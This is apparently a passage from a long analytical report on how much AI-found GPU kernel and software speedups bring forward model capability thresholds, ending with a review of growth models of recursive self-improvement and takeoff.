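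Each recent Nvidia generation has changed how data reaches the multiplication units, so kernels have to be reorganized to keep those units busy, according to *GPU-Tile-Sim* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The A100 introduced copying that runs in the background, the H100 added a dedicated copying unit, and Blackwell chips have a separate on-chip memory for the results of multiplications. Some H100 code doesn't run on Blackwell chips at all, because they don't support the H100's multiplication instructions.

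#### How FlashAttention-4 handles an unbalanced chip

Between the H100 and the B200, the number of multiplication operations each processor can do per cycle doubled. But each processor still calculates only 16 exponentials per cycle for softmax, and still reads only 128 bytes per cycle from its fast shared memory. Zadouri and colleagues calculate what this means for a tile of 256 queries and 128 keys, with 128 numbers in each vector:

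multiplication: 4 × 256 × 128 × 128 / 8,192 = 2,048 cycles

exponentials: 256 × 128 / 16 = 2,048 cycles

The multiplications would take twice as long as the exponentials on an H100, but the two take equally long on a B200, so a B200 kernel that did one after the other could not exceed 50% utilization. FlashAttention-4 alternates between two groups of queries, so that the chip multiplies for one group while it calculates softmax for the other.

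The kernel also moves 10 to 25% of the exponentials to the chip's general arithmetic units. It splits each one into two factors:

2^x = 2^⌊x⌋ × 2^(x − ⌊x⌋)

Here ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down to a whole number. The chip can produce the first factor by changing a few bits, and a cubic polynomial approximates the second. The approximation is less accurate than the chip's own exponential unit, but rounding the result to 16 bits hides nearly all of the difference. FlashAttention-4 also skips most rescaling of the running output, doing it only when the largest score has risen enough to change the scale by a factor of more than 256.

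In training, the bottleneck is instead moving data through shared memory in the backward pass, which would take 3,328 cycles per tile, compared with 2,560 for the multiplications. Zadouri and colleagues cut the data movement to 2,688 cycles by pairing thread blocks so that each loads half of the data. The Meta and Colfax engineers later brought the estimate down to about 2,430 by storing part of the gradient in 16 bits instead of 32, which made multiplication the slowest step again. Nvidia's newer B300 eases the forward-pass bottleneck in hardware by calculating exponentials twice as fast.

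Kernel writers have therefore had roughly a factor of two in speed to recover on each new chip. AI could shorten that work, since AVO's agent, which had existing kernels to study, took a week where engineers had taken months. Developers would then get a new chip's full speed sooner, but they still couldn't exceed its peak.

### Four-bit attention

Using less precise numbers raises the chip's peak speed. AnandTech lists 4,500 trillion operations per second for the B200 with 8-bit numbers and 9,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers. Kernels that use less precise numbers don't compute quite the same function, so they are systems optimizations only in a loose sense, and the loss of accuracy can matter a lot at 4 bits. The 4-bit formats used for attention allow only eight magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6), so the chip also needs a scale factor for each block of 16 or 32 numbers.

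In *MpFA*, Deng, Fang and Dong (2026) tested how much this higher peak speeds up causal attention on a data-center Blackwell chip. They always multiplied queries by keys in 4 bits, and varied the precision for multiplying softmax weights by values. The table compares their speeds at 64K tokens with those of 16-bit FlashAttention-4.

| Precision of weights × values | Speedup predicted from multiplication alone | Measured speedup |
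|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 4.00× | 0.87× |
| 8-bit | 2.67× | 1.38× |
| 16-bit | 1.60× | 1.11× |

The version with the highest peak speed was slower than ordinary 16-bit attention. The softmax weights are new in every tile, so the kernel must find a scale factor for each small block of them and move them to a different on-chip memory before multiplying them. Using 8-bit weights avoids both operations, but even then the multiplications took only 384 of the 1,235 cycles per step, while the exponentials alone took 417. Once multiplication is this fast, softmax limits the speed, so the gap to the chip's 4-bit peak is a poor guide to how much speed a better kernel could recover.

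The mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that Deng and colleagues chose lowered accuracy. A correction that took about 2% of the kernel's time recovered an average of 62.5% of the lost accuracy across two models and five sets of tests. Nvidia, the manufacturer, states that models in its 4-bit format are often within about 1% of their 8-bit accuracy, but that figure is for running models in general, and attention is especially sensitive to rounding.

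Hu (2026), in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4*, sped up full 4-bit attention further by skipping the accurate exponential. Hu's kernel converts each score directly to one of the eight allowed magnitudes, and on favorable input shapes it ran at up to 2.13 times the speed of 16-bit FlashAttention-4. The benchmark tested non-causal attention, which text-generating models don't use, with queries, keys and values that were already in 4 bits. In a separate test on random scores, rounding the weights to 4 bits set about 4% of the total weight to zero, and the output error was about 15% of the output's size.

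Training is less tolerant of such errors. In Hu's tests, every training run with 4-bit weights and values diverged. With 8-bit weights and values, a full training step for an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU was at most 1.14 times as fast as with 16-bit attention. So far, the large increase in peak speed has produced modest gains in training and text generation, usually with some loss of accuracy.

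### Code that starts far below its ceiling

If a new kernel does the same arithmetic s times as fast on the same chip, the old one can't have used more than 1/s of the chip's peak speed. When AVO's agent rewrote the Gated DeltaNet operation, the running time for eight sequences of 4K tokens fell from 1.785 to 0.435 milliseconds. Although the original came from a specialist library, it can't have run at more than about 24% of the peak, and kernels for new operations often start this low.

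Companies' own code can have just as much room for speedups. In Google's May 2026 announcement, Novikov and colleagues report that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. They also report that AlphaEvolve made Schrödinger, which makes software for drug and materials research, about four times as fast at both training and running its neural networks that predict the forces between atoms. If these were pure systems optimizations, Klarna's code had been running at no more than half of its hardware's peak and Schrödinger's at no more than a quarter.

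Klarna's result probably isn't a pure systems optimization, because the model's quality also improved. Running the same computation faster can't improve quality by itself, so either AlphaEvolve also changed the model or its training, or Klarna used some of the saved time to train for longer. The announcement doesn't describe the starting code, the hardware or the changes for either company, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain an experienced engineer would have found in a few days. Schrödinger's technical lead says companies can now screen candidate molecules "in days rather than months", but a fourfold speedup would only cut a month to about a week.

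These gains are several times larger than those on expert-tuned attention. They are most valuable to organizations without kernel specialists, which are also the least likely to train the most capable models. Most of the speedups AI finds in this kind of code will help companies catch up to what the leading developers can already do.

### Whether an opening like FlashAttention's remains

In 2022, Dao and colleagues found room to speed up attention by changing how it used memory. Standard attention stored two huge tables in memory, and FlashAttention eliminated them without changing the result.

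An AI system would now find almost no wasted memory traffic to remove from attention in training. When the Meta and Colfax engineers profiled an earlier version of their backward pass at 8K tokens, the main memory was active only 3% of the time, while the multiplication units were active 75% of the time. The remaining delay was on the chip itself, where some multiplications waited for the results of others.

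Communication between chips is a more promising place to look. From the A100 to the B200, peak 16-bit arithmetic speed grew about sevenfold, from 312 to 2,250 trillion operations per second. The links between chips only tripled in speed, from 600 to 1,800 GB per second, according to AnandTech. At full speed, a B200 can therefore exchange less than half as much data per operation as an A100. Moving data already took most of the time when Fu and colleagues trained on 80K-token inputs. Overlapping communication with arithmetic can hide some of the delay, but chips that depend on each other's results still have to exchange them.

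The opportunity most like the one FlashAttention used is in generating text from a long input. The model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache and reads the whole cache for every new token. Deng and colleagues timed a Blackwell GPU running Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, on 128K tokens of context. Attention took 72.5% of the GPU's time while it read the input and 91.4% while it generated the output.

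The cache is also large. This model has 32 layers, and each stores 8 heads of keys and values with 128 numbers per vector. At 2 bytes per number, that is about 131 KB per token, or 17 GB for a single conversation of 128K tokens. A kernel can read the cache more efficiently by spreading the work across the chip. Deng and colleagues' kernel for generating text, which also uses less precise numbers, was on average 2.08 times as fast as FlashAttention-4. At 128K tokens, that speedup would make generation about 1.9 times as fast overall.

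Some of that advantage comes from the choice of baseline. In a complete serving system, their method produced 2.81 times as much output as 16-bit FlashAttention-4, but only 1.06 times as much as an existing 8-bit kernel from the FlashInfer library.

An exact kernel also can't eliminate the cache the way FlashAttention eliminated the stored tables, because the model needs the cached keys and values for every later token. Deng and colleagues cut the cache to about 6.7 GB for the same conversation by rounding its contents. Grouped-query attention and Gated DeltaNet also need less storage, but, like rounding, they change what the model computes.

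## Whether any threshold lies within reach

A faster kernel gives models a new ability only if some useful task is slightly beyond what developers can afford. Some such tasks probably exist, but the largest developers add computing power so quickly that they would usually reach them within weeks or months anyway. Speedups matter more to people with fixed budgets and for tasks limited by delay or memory. Optimizations found by AI have made at least one quantum computation practical, but there seems to be no comparable case for a language model.

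### How much sooner a speedup brings a threshold

Suppose a developer's largest training run uses C₀ operations today, and that this number grows g-fold each year. A new ability needs a run of C* operations. The developer gets there after t years, when C₀gᵗ = C*, so:

t = ln(C*/C₀) / ln g

If better software makes the whole run c times as fast, the developer gets c times as many operations from the same chips, and C₀ becomes cC₀. Subtracting the new waiting time from the old one gives:

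time gained = ln c / ln g

C* and C₀ cancel out, so a given speedup brings every compute threshold forward by the same amount, however far away the threshold is.

The answer depends on g. Earlier comparisons in this text used 4.1, a figure for notable models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows more slowly, by a factor of 2.5 a year, and chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year. The table applies the formula to these three rates.

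| Speedup of the whole job | Frontier developer (5× a year) | Growth in line with chip sales (2.5×) | Fixed budget (1.49×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01× | 2 days | 4 days | 9 days |
| 1.1× | 22 days | 38 days | 3 months |
| 1.25× | 7 weeks | 3 months | 7 months |
| 1.35× | 10 weeks | 4 months | 9 months |
| 2× | 5 months | 9 months | 1.7 years |
| 4× | 10 months | 1.5 years | 3.5 years |

AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini's training belongs in the top row, and OpenAI's 20% cut in serving costs belongs in the 1.25× row. The best AI-written attention kernel could still give anyone at most the gain in the 1.35× row, and only if attention took up all of the running time.

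With enough different tasks, some will always need only 10% more compute than developers have, but a frontier developer would reach those tasks in about three weeks without any speedup. The model would also improve only slightly. On the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small transformers, 1.35 times the compute removes less than 3% of the error that more training could still remove. A speedup of this size would bring a new ability only if the threshold lay within that improvement.

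#### Whether compute will keep growing this fast

If growth in compute slows, each speedup is equivalent to a longer period of that growth. The 5× growth figure may be too high, because outsiders have to estimate the compute used in most recent training runs and could be overestimating it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a December 2026 article by Anthropic's chief science officer with data on the company's models, prompted a discussion of how little compute some of them had needed. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, most of Anthropic's frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including the later stages of training, though a reply points out that the largest Claude models may have used more.

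Chip supply may also become a constraint. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so their compute has been able to grow faster than the world's total. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is growing by a factor of 4 each year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI. Epoch AI expects the top companies to hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more on how many chips the world makes. They would then move towards the middle column of the table, where each speedup is worth about 1.8 times as much time.

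Better algorithms, by contrast, bring the same thresholds closer without any extra chips. Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, which is about 2.5-fold a year. If that rate continued on top of fivefold annual growth in compute, doubling the speed of a training run would bring a threshold forward by about three months instead of five. The true figure is probably between three and five months, since Gundlach and colleagues attribute much of the apparent algorithmic gain to the growth in compute itself.

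### Longer inputs cost the square of the speedup

Input length follows a harsher rule, because the attention arithmetic for one input grows with the square of its length. If attention takes nearly all the time, an input of N tokens costs kN²/c with a kernel c times as fast, where k is a constant. For a fixed budget B, the longest affordable input is:

N = √(cB/k)

The input length that can be processed in a given time therefore grows only with the square root of the speedup. A kernel that runs 10% faster allows an input about 5% longer, and one that runs 4 times as fast allows an input twice as long. The remaining 1.35x speedup would stretch a 128K-token input to about 149K tokens. Going from 128K to a million tokens in the same time would take a kernel about 64 times as fast, far beyond the peak speed of any current chip.

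A faster attention kernel helps less when attention takes a smaller share of the running time. If attention takes half the time and the rest of the work grows in proportion to length, doubling the speed of attention allows an input 24% longer in the same total time, compared with 41% if attention took all of it.

Dao's figure of a 16K context for the former price of 8K is a larger gain than the square-root rule gives because it assumes a fixed amount of training text. The square-root rule applies when the number of inputs stays the same, for example when a company answers the same number of questions about longer documents.

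FlashAttention's memory saving grew with the length of the input, so it followed neither rule. No constant-factor saving can match that. For example, shrinking the attention tables to a quarter of their size would only have doubled the length that fits on a chip.

### Where more chips don't help

The formula assumes that a developer can wait for more compute and then use it on the task. That assumption often fails.

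**Fixed budgets.** A university group with the same grant every year gains only from cheaper chips, so a doubling in speed is worth 1.7 years to it, as the table shows, and may decide whether a project happens. Budgets also limit AI agents. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what agents can do, usually with a cap on the compute each agent may use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents can solve harder tasks when the cap is raised, and that modest limits understate their ability on hacking tasks. Code that serves a model at a 20% lower cost gives an agent 25% more tokens for the same money, so it could let that user's agent complete some tasks that the same agent could already do with a larger budget.

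**Delay.** A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before. More chips let a company serve more users at once, but after a point they do little to speed up a single answer. The company Kog argues in *Real-time LLM Inference on Standard GPUs* that agents have made the speed of a single request the measure that matters. An agent needs about 33 minutes to write 100,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second, and 33 seconds at 3,000, the speed Kog advertises. At 3,000 tokens per second, each token takes about a third of a millisecond. A delay of 38 microseconds per token, as much as Oliaro and colleagues removed from their host code, would add more than a tenth to that time.

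**Memory.** A phone or laptop has a fixed amount of memory, and buying more chips is not an option. Memory limits are less strict in a data center, because engineers can spread one long input across many GPUs. *Long-Context Attention Benchmark* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares five ways of doing this, with inputs of up to 512K tokens and clusters of up to 96 GPUs. In one, each GPU holds a slice of the text and passes its keys and values around a ring of GPUs. In another, the GPUs alternate between dividing the work by position in the text and by attention head, so the number of heads limits how many GPUs can help. With these methods, which researchers designed, a developer can often get past a memory limit by buying more GPUs.

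Ten successive speedups of 1.1 times each would make a run 2.6 times as fast if they multiplied. A frontier developer whose compute grows fivefold a year would otherwise wait seven months for that gain. But gains rarely multiply fully. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain from a set of changes to model design and training that would have given 21.7-fold if the individual gains had multiplied. At the same growth rate, that is the difference between 15 and 23 months. Kernel speedups are also limited by the share of the run that each kernel takes up (Amdahl's law) and by each chip's peak speed.

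Speedups that arrived every year, by contrast, would raise g itself. With a further speedup of 1.25 times each year, effective compute would grow 6.25 times a year instead of 5, and would reach a threshold at 25 times today's compute in 21 months instead of 24.

### A molecule on a quantum computer

The best-documented claim that an AI-found optimization made something possible concerns Google's quantum processor, Willow. Novikov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that AlphaEvolve had "made it possible to run complex molecular simulations" on Willow by suggesting circuits with 10 times lower error. *Quantum computation of molecular geometry via many-body nuclear spin echoes* (Zhang, Cortiñas and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, a collaboration that included Google and the University of California, Berkeley.

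The team wanted to know the angle between two rings of carbon atoms in a small molecule. They used magnetic pulses to spread a signal from one atomic nucleus through the others, disturbed some distant nuclei, and then reversed the process to see how much of the signal came back, which depends on the distances between the atoms. They simulated the same process for nine candidate descriptions of how the rings rotate and chose the one that best matched the measurement. Exact simulation on an ordinary computer gets exponentially harder as the number of nuclei grows, so a quantum computer might eventually help.

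A quantum computer simulates such a process in steps, each made of many gates, the basic operations on its quantum bits (qubits). Longer steps make the simulation less accurate, but shorter steps require more gates, and every gate adds noise. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a fine-grained simulation of toluene, a simpler molecule that needed nine qubits, would take 3,600 two-qubit gates. Even at 99.8% accuracy per gate, the fidelity of the whole run would be about 0.0007, where 1 is perfect.

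AlphaEvolve worked on the harder molecule, which needed 15 qubits. It started from a human-written program that generates circuits with a standard formula, and rewrote the program to reduce the average error, which fell from 10.4% to 0.82%. No circuit used more than 792 two-qubit gates. By the same rough calculation as for toluene, a run of that size has a fidelity of about 0.2, enough for the team to correct for much of the noise. The quantum computer gave an angle of 40° ± 3°, and a simulation on ordinary computers gave 41.5° ± 0.2°.

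So AlphaEvolve's circuits probably crossed a threshold, but a narrow one. With the team's standard formula, Willow could not have simulated this molecule with useful accuracy. But ordinary computers could already do so, and more precisely, and the team had simulated toluene on Willow without AlphaEvolve. Given time, a specialist might also have improved on the standard formula. Each of the main ideas in the final program appears in at least one of the team's prompts to AlphaEvolve, and some were already in the literature.

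The method does not yet extend to molecules that ordinary computers can't simulate. AlphaEvolve scored each attempt against exact answers, which the team had to compute in advance on ordinary computers. The program it wrote also often failed on times and settings outside the range it was tuned on. Zhang and colleagues estimate that simulating 50 nuclei with simple methods would take 100,000 to a million gates, and they don't expect better hardware alone to be enough.

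The AlphaEvolve case applies only partly to language models. Noise puts a hard limit on how long a quantum computation can run, and better software can get past that limit where buying more processors can't. Training a language model has no equivalent limit, since a developer can usually add chips or wait longer. AlphaEvolve also changed the approximation that the quantum computer calculates, so its program isn't a systems optimization in the strict sense. The equivalent in a language model would be a new form of approximate attention, not a faster kernel for an existing form.

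### Larger simulations of chips

Novikov and colleagues also report that Substrate, a semiconductor company, used AlphaEvolve on its software for simulating lithography, the step in chipmaking that prints circuit patterns onto silicon. AlphaEvolve made the code several times as fast, "enabling them to run significantly larger simulations of advanced semiconductors".

This case is closer to the kernels that run language models, because the change appears to be mainly in speed. But the evidence that it crossed a threshold is thin. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) repeats the claim and quotes Substrate's chief executive, James Proud, who says that AlphaEvolve "transformed the speed and efficiency" of the software. Neither announcement gives the speedup, the size of the simulations before and after, or a reason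 Substrate could not have run the larger ones on more machines. If the computation a simulation needs is proportional to the area of chip it covers, a fourfold speedup would let the company simulate a square with sides twice as long in the same time. That could be very useful to engineers, but it would be the same kind of simulation over a larger area.

Other customers' accounts suggest that AlphaEvolve's more surprising results come from changing the method rather than running it faster. The chemical company BASF says several attempts to model its supply network failed before AlphaEvolve produced a working model, a gain in what the model captures. Klarna's engineers, whose training code became twice as fast, credit "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried". This supports the suspicion that AlphaEvolve changed Klarna's model as well as its speed.

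People had already crossed the main threshold before Schrödinger got its fourfold speedup. Nawalgaria explains in a post on that project that chemists used to choose between fast, imprecise simulations and accurate ones that were too slow for large jobs. Neural networks trained on accurate data removed that trade-off, and AlphaEvolve then made the networks faster.

### Candidates in language models

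As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have published a case in which a systems optimization found by AI let a language model do something it could not do before. The published results are lower costs and faster responses. But some thresholds look close enough for faster software to matter, and people have recently crossed at least one of them.

#### Long inputs and long sessions

People have already made changes that let some models accept 10 million tokens, according to Bu and colleagues. For frontier developers, reaching a million tokens is therefore a matter of cost, and under the square-root rule an exact kernel can do little to extend that length.

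Long agent sessions are a better example of software removing a barrier. Over hours of work, a model builds up a large key-value cache, and moving part of it from the GPU to the computer's main memory frees space for other sessions. Until 2026, some widely used serving software could not do this for hybrid models, which mix several kinds of attention. Each kind stores its cache in a different shape and keeps it for a different length of time, but the software was written for a single layout. *AgentX industry impact · Inference engine* says that offloading was "unavailable for exactly the models whose long sessions needed it most" until developers rewrote the software, and credits SemiAnalysis's AgentX project with driving the work. This systems optimization relaxed a memory limit, much as FlashAttention did, although operators could also have bought more GPUs. SemiAnalysis does not attribute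 the idea to AI.

Video is a harder case because models that generate it use attention over a very large number of tokens. Latent Space, a technology podcast, describes an "enormous compute barrier" to making long, coherent videos. The guests, engineers at the AI infrastructure company Baseten, expect further gains of 20%, 100% or even 200% from optimizing how models run. If the number of tokens grows with the length of the clip and attention dominates the computation, the compute needed grows with roughly the square of the length. A 200% gain, or threefold speedup, would then extend a 10-second clip to about 17 seconds with the same compute. Longer videos will probably need sparse attention or other changes to the model. According to Summify, an automatic summary of the discussion, the language model GLM-5.2 wrote some of the kernels in Baseten's own system. That is an AI contribution to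 this kind of speedup, but there is no sign that it made a new kind of video possible.

#### Real-time use

Delay is the most promising candidate, because adding chips helps with it least and faster kernels reduce it directly. A voice assistant that answers too slowly is useless for conversation, however cheap it is. An agent that takes half an hour per attempt can't help someone who needs an answer during a meeting.

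The evidence so far comes from small models. Kog demonstrated its speed with a coding model of 2 billion parameters, which it says is not a frontier model, and its engineers wrote the low-level code by hand. Together AI's agents beat kernels written by human engineers on an even smaller model, but the engineers' version already generated text many times faster than anyone can read. Among frontier models, OpenAI's fast mode for GPT-6 Astra would be a plausible case of AI-written software opening up new uses if kernels that Astra wrote turned out to account for much of the mode's speed.

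#### Longer reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan says this is the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. The model generates every attempt token by token, so anything that makes a model generate text faster also speeds up this training.

On long tasks, delay may matter as much as cost. An attempt that takes a million tokens lasts about 5.6 hours at 50 tokens per second. A developer with more chips can run more attempts in parallel, but each still takes as long. If training needed 100 rounds in sequence, the attempts alone would take about 23 days. A 28% speedup like Together AI's would cut that to about 18 days. Developers can also shorten the wait in other ways, such as updating the model without waiting for every attempt to finish. A speedup of this size is therefore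 more likely to shorten a training run than to determine whether the run happens.

#### Small devices

Phones and laptops have the firmest memory limits, but an exact kernel can't do much about them. A model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, before counting its cache, which is more memory than most phones have available. Rounding the parameters to 4 bits cuts that to about 4 GB but changes what the model computes. Faster kernels can make a model that already fits respond sooner and use less battery, but to fit a larger one, developers have to change the model or its precision.

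## What this means for takeoff arguments that discount efficiency

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Many arguments for a fast takeoff depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then help more. Efficiency gains could feed this loop by letting the same chips run more AI researchers. Lambert expects better infrastructure to speed up research once, after which other limits take over. Growth models give some support to Lambert's view for kernels, but they leave the question open for AI software as a whole.

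### How the growth model works

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the model that several recent studies share. It adapts the economist Charles Jones's 1995 theory of how research produces new technology. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, L the amount of research labor, and Ȧ the rate at which efficiency rises:

Ȧ = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers produce only about 1.5 times as much. The exponent β, which is above 0, accounts for improvements getting harder to find as efficiency rises.

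The second step applies once AI can do the research as well as people can. If new software needs half as much compute per AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. The amount of AI labor is therefore the available compute, C, times the efficiency of the software:

L = C · A

Substituting this into the first equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

Ȧ/A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

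If compute stays constant, each improvement makes growth faster when λ is greater than β, because the gain from extra labor outweighs the loss from harder ideas. When λ is smaller than β, AI still improves itself, but ever more slowly. Researchers often use the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to software research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Growth accelerates when r is above 1.

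*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives an example that measures progress in research papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. The scenarios in the table differ only in how many papers each further doubling takes.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (tripling) | Months | Papers needed (growing 1.5 times) | Months |
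|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

These scenarios involve no duplicated effort, so λ is 1, and the number of papers needed grows by a factor of 2^β with each doubling. That makes β about 1.6 in the first scenario and 0.6 in the second. Progress slows down in the first scenario. In the second, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so in theory an unlimited number of doublings would fit into eight months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, because some limit would intervene first.

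The AI researchers in this example never become more able. They only become cheaper to run, so the example isolates the effect of efficiency.

### Whether efficiency alone is enough

Eth and Davidson think r could well be above 1. They estimate it by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For image recognition between 2012 and 2022, they cite an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other areas run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. After allowing for gains that these figures miss, Eth and Davidson arrive at a best guess of about 1 to 4 for AI software today.

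Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from the same 1.4 and adjust it step by step.

| Adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Developers can use training efficiency to make models more capable | 2.8 |
| Better prompting, fine-tuning and tools add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
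| The largest possible training run stops growing | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software improves | 1.2 |

They treat the final figure as the median of a range from 0.4 to 3.6. From it, they estimate a 60% chance that AI software would produce more than three years' worth of recent AI progress in under a year, and a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten years' worth. Both forecasts start when AI can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold compute constant, which makes them conservative.

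The table shows how much the result depends on capability. Davidson and Houlden therefore give a variant that counts only efficiency. They reduce 1.4 to about 1 because an improvement in training efficiency usually brings a smaller improvement in runtime efficiency. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to allow for techniques such as distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one), rounding and better caching. They conclude that r is still fairly likely to exceed 1.

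But the variant leaves out the table's last three adjustments. The two for constant compute together multiply the estimate by about 0.42, which would lower the range to roughly 0.4 to 0.8. So on Davidson and Houlden's figures, efficiency alone would probably produce a slowing loop. Acceleration becomes likely only if developers use efficiency gains to build more capable models.

A developer can use a training improvement to offer the same ability more cheaply, as OpenAI mostly did with GPT-3.5 Turbo, or to train a better model, as it did with GPT-4. Eth and Davidson expect developers to train better models, which they say developers are generally much more excited by. They also write that qualitatively new abilities matter much more than pure efficiency gains, so even these supporters of a fast takeoff discount efficiency to some extent.

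### Two reasons to discount it

Ord agrees with the mathematics but objects to the name "intelligence explosion". When A stands for computational efficiency, the growth model predicts a rapidly growing number of AI workers but doesn't describe how intelligent they are, so it describes an "efficiency explosion", or a labor explosion. Ord points out that current methods might not produce a system that excels at everything, even with unlimited compute. Much recent progress has come from training models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and progress may level off where no such check exists.

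Yet Ord also calls the model "something of a lower bound". The AI researchers could work at every point on becoming more intelligent as well as cheaper to run, and the best plan would presumably include both. This is a strong reply to anyone who dismisses efficiency entirely, but it assumes that AI can already do research as well as people. Until then, extra copies help only with the parts of research that AI can do.

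*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which the wider economy needs. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI's usefulness elsewhere rose slowly. Kernel writing is a clear example of a narrow capability, since a computer can score every attempt. Cunningham and colleagues allow that narrow progress could spill over into broad capabilities if, for example, a system built to do well on research benchmarks discovered a way for models to learn from very little data.

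They also test whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself without more people or chips. Three quantities, multiplied together, must exceed 1:

(return to research) × (research gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They set the first quantity at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third at about 6.5, based on how the index has risen with training compute. The second must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means a model that scores one point higher would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

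To see whether it does, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported in April 2026 that a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about 4 times as productive. If the whole gain came over those 16 points, each point multiplied productivity by 4^(1/16), a gain of about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high, which would make 9% too high as well. They also expect the gain per point to rise, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

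The gap between 9% and 15% is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, that algorithmic efficiency improves 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold. That change alone would lower the requirement to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. Faster growth in research effort would raise the requirement again, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In a short note on the work, two of the researchers, both at METR, write that they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

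### Where kernels enter the growth model

Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If researchers measure compute in operations, a faster kernel does not raise algorithmic efficiency. But their example, the roughly 700-fold fall in the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, does include gains from faster kernels.

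Measuring compute in chip-hours brings kernels into the equation. Let H be the number of chip-hours, F the peak number of operations a chip can do in an hour, and u the share of that peak that the software achieves. Then:

L = H · F · u · A

A kernel raises u, which has the same effect on L as buying more chips. Faster kernels also speed up the experiments that researchers run on those chips. This matters because Davidson and Houlden treat research as a mixture of labor and experiments in equal proportions:

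research effort = labor^0.5 × experimental compute^0.5

They assume λ is 0.6, so doubling both labor and experimental compute makes software improve about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6). Doubling only the labor makes it improve about 1.2 times as fast (2^0.3). A general speedup therefore helps research more than an algorithm that only reduces the compute needed to run AI researchers.

The table applies this to three gains, assuming that AI already does all the research.

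| Improvement | What it speeds up | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 20% cut in the cost of running models | Labor only | 1.07× |
| Utilization rises from 74% to 100% | Labor and experiments | 1.20× |
| Utilization rises from 50% to 100% | Labor and experiments | 1.52× |

The first row is OpenAI's saving with GPT-5.6, and the second is the most anyone could still gain from the best AI-written attention kernel, if attention took up all the time. These gains are useful, but each happens only once. In the growth equation, u multiplies the whole growth rate and leaves λ and β unchanged, so it can't turn a slowing loop into an accelerating one. If AI systems only improved kernels, starting at 50% of peak speed, the first doubling of efficiency would bring the kernels to peak speed, and a second would be impossible.

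Cunningham and colleagues use the same case, a kernel at 50% efficiency, to explain why AI progress may come in "growth spurts". A spurt ends when the part AI is improving reaches its ceiling or when another part becomes the bottleneck, as Amdahl's law predicts.

Davidson and Houlden guess that AI software as a whole could become between a million and 10 quadrillion times as efficient after AI takes over the research. That is 20 to 53 doublings, and kernels could supply about one of them. The guess is very rough, but even if it were off by a factor of a thousand, kernels would still be a small part of the total.

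New chips reopen the gap between kernel speed and the hardware's peak speed, and AI could close it within days each time. But kernel progress would then depend on how fast companies can design and manufacture chips, which is the constraint that a software-only takeoff is supposed to avoid.

#### Shorter training runs

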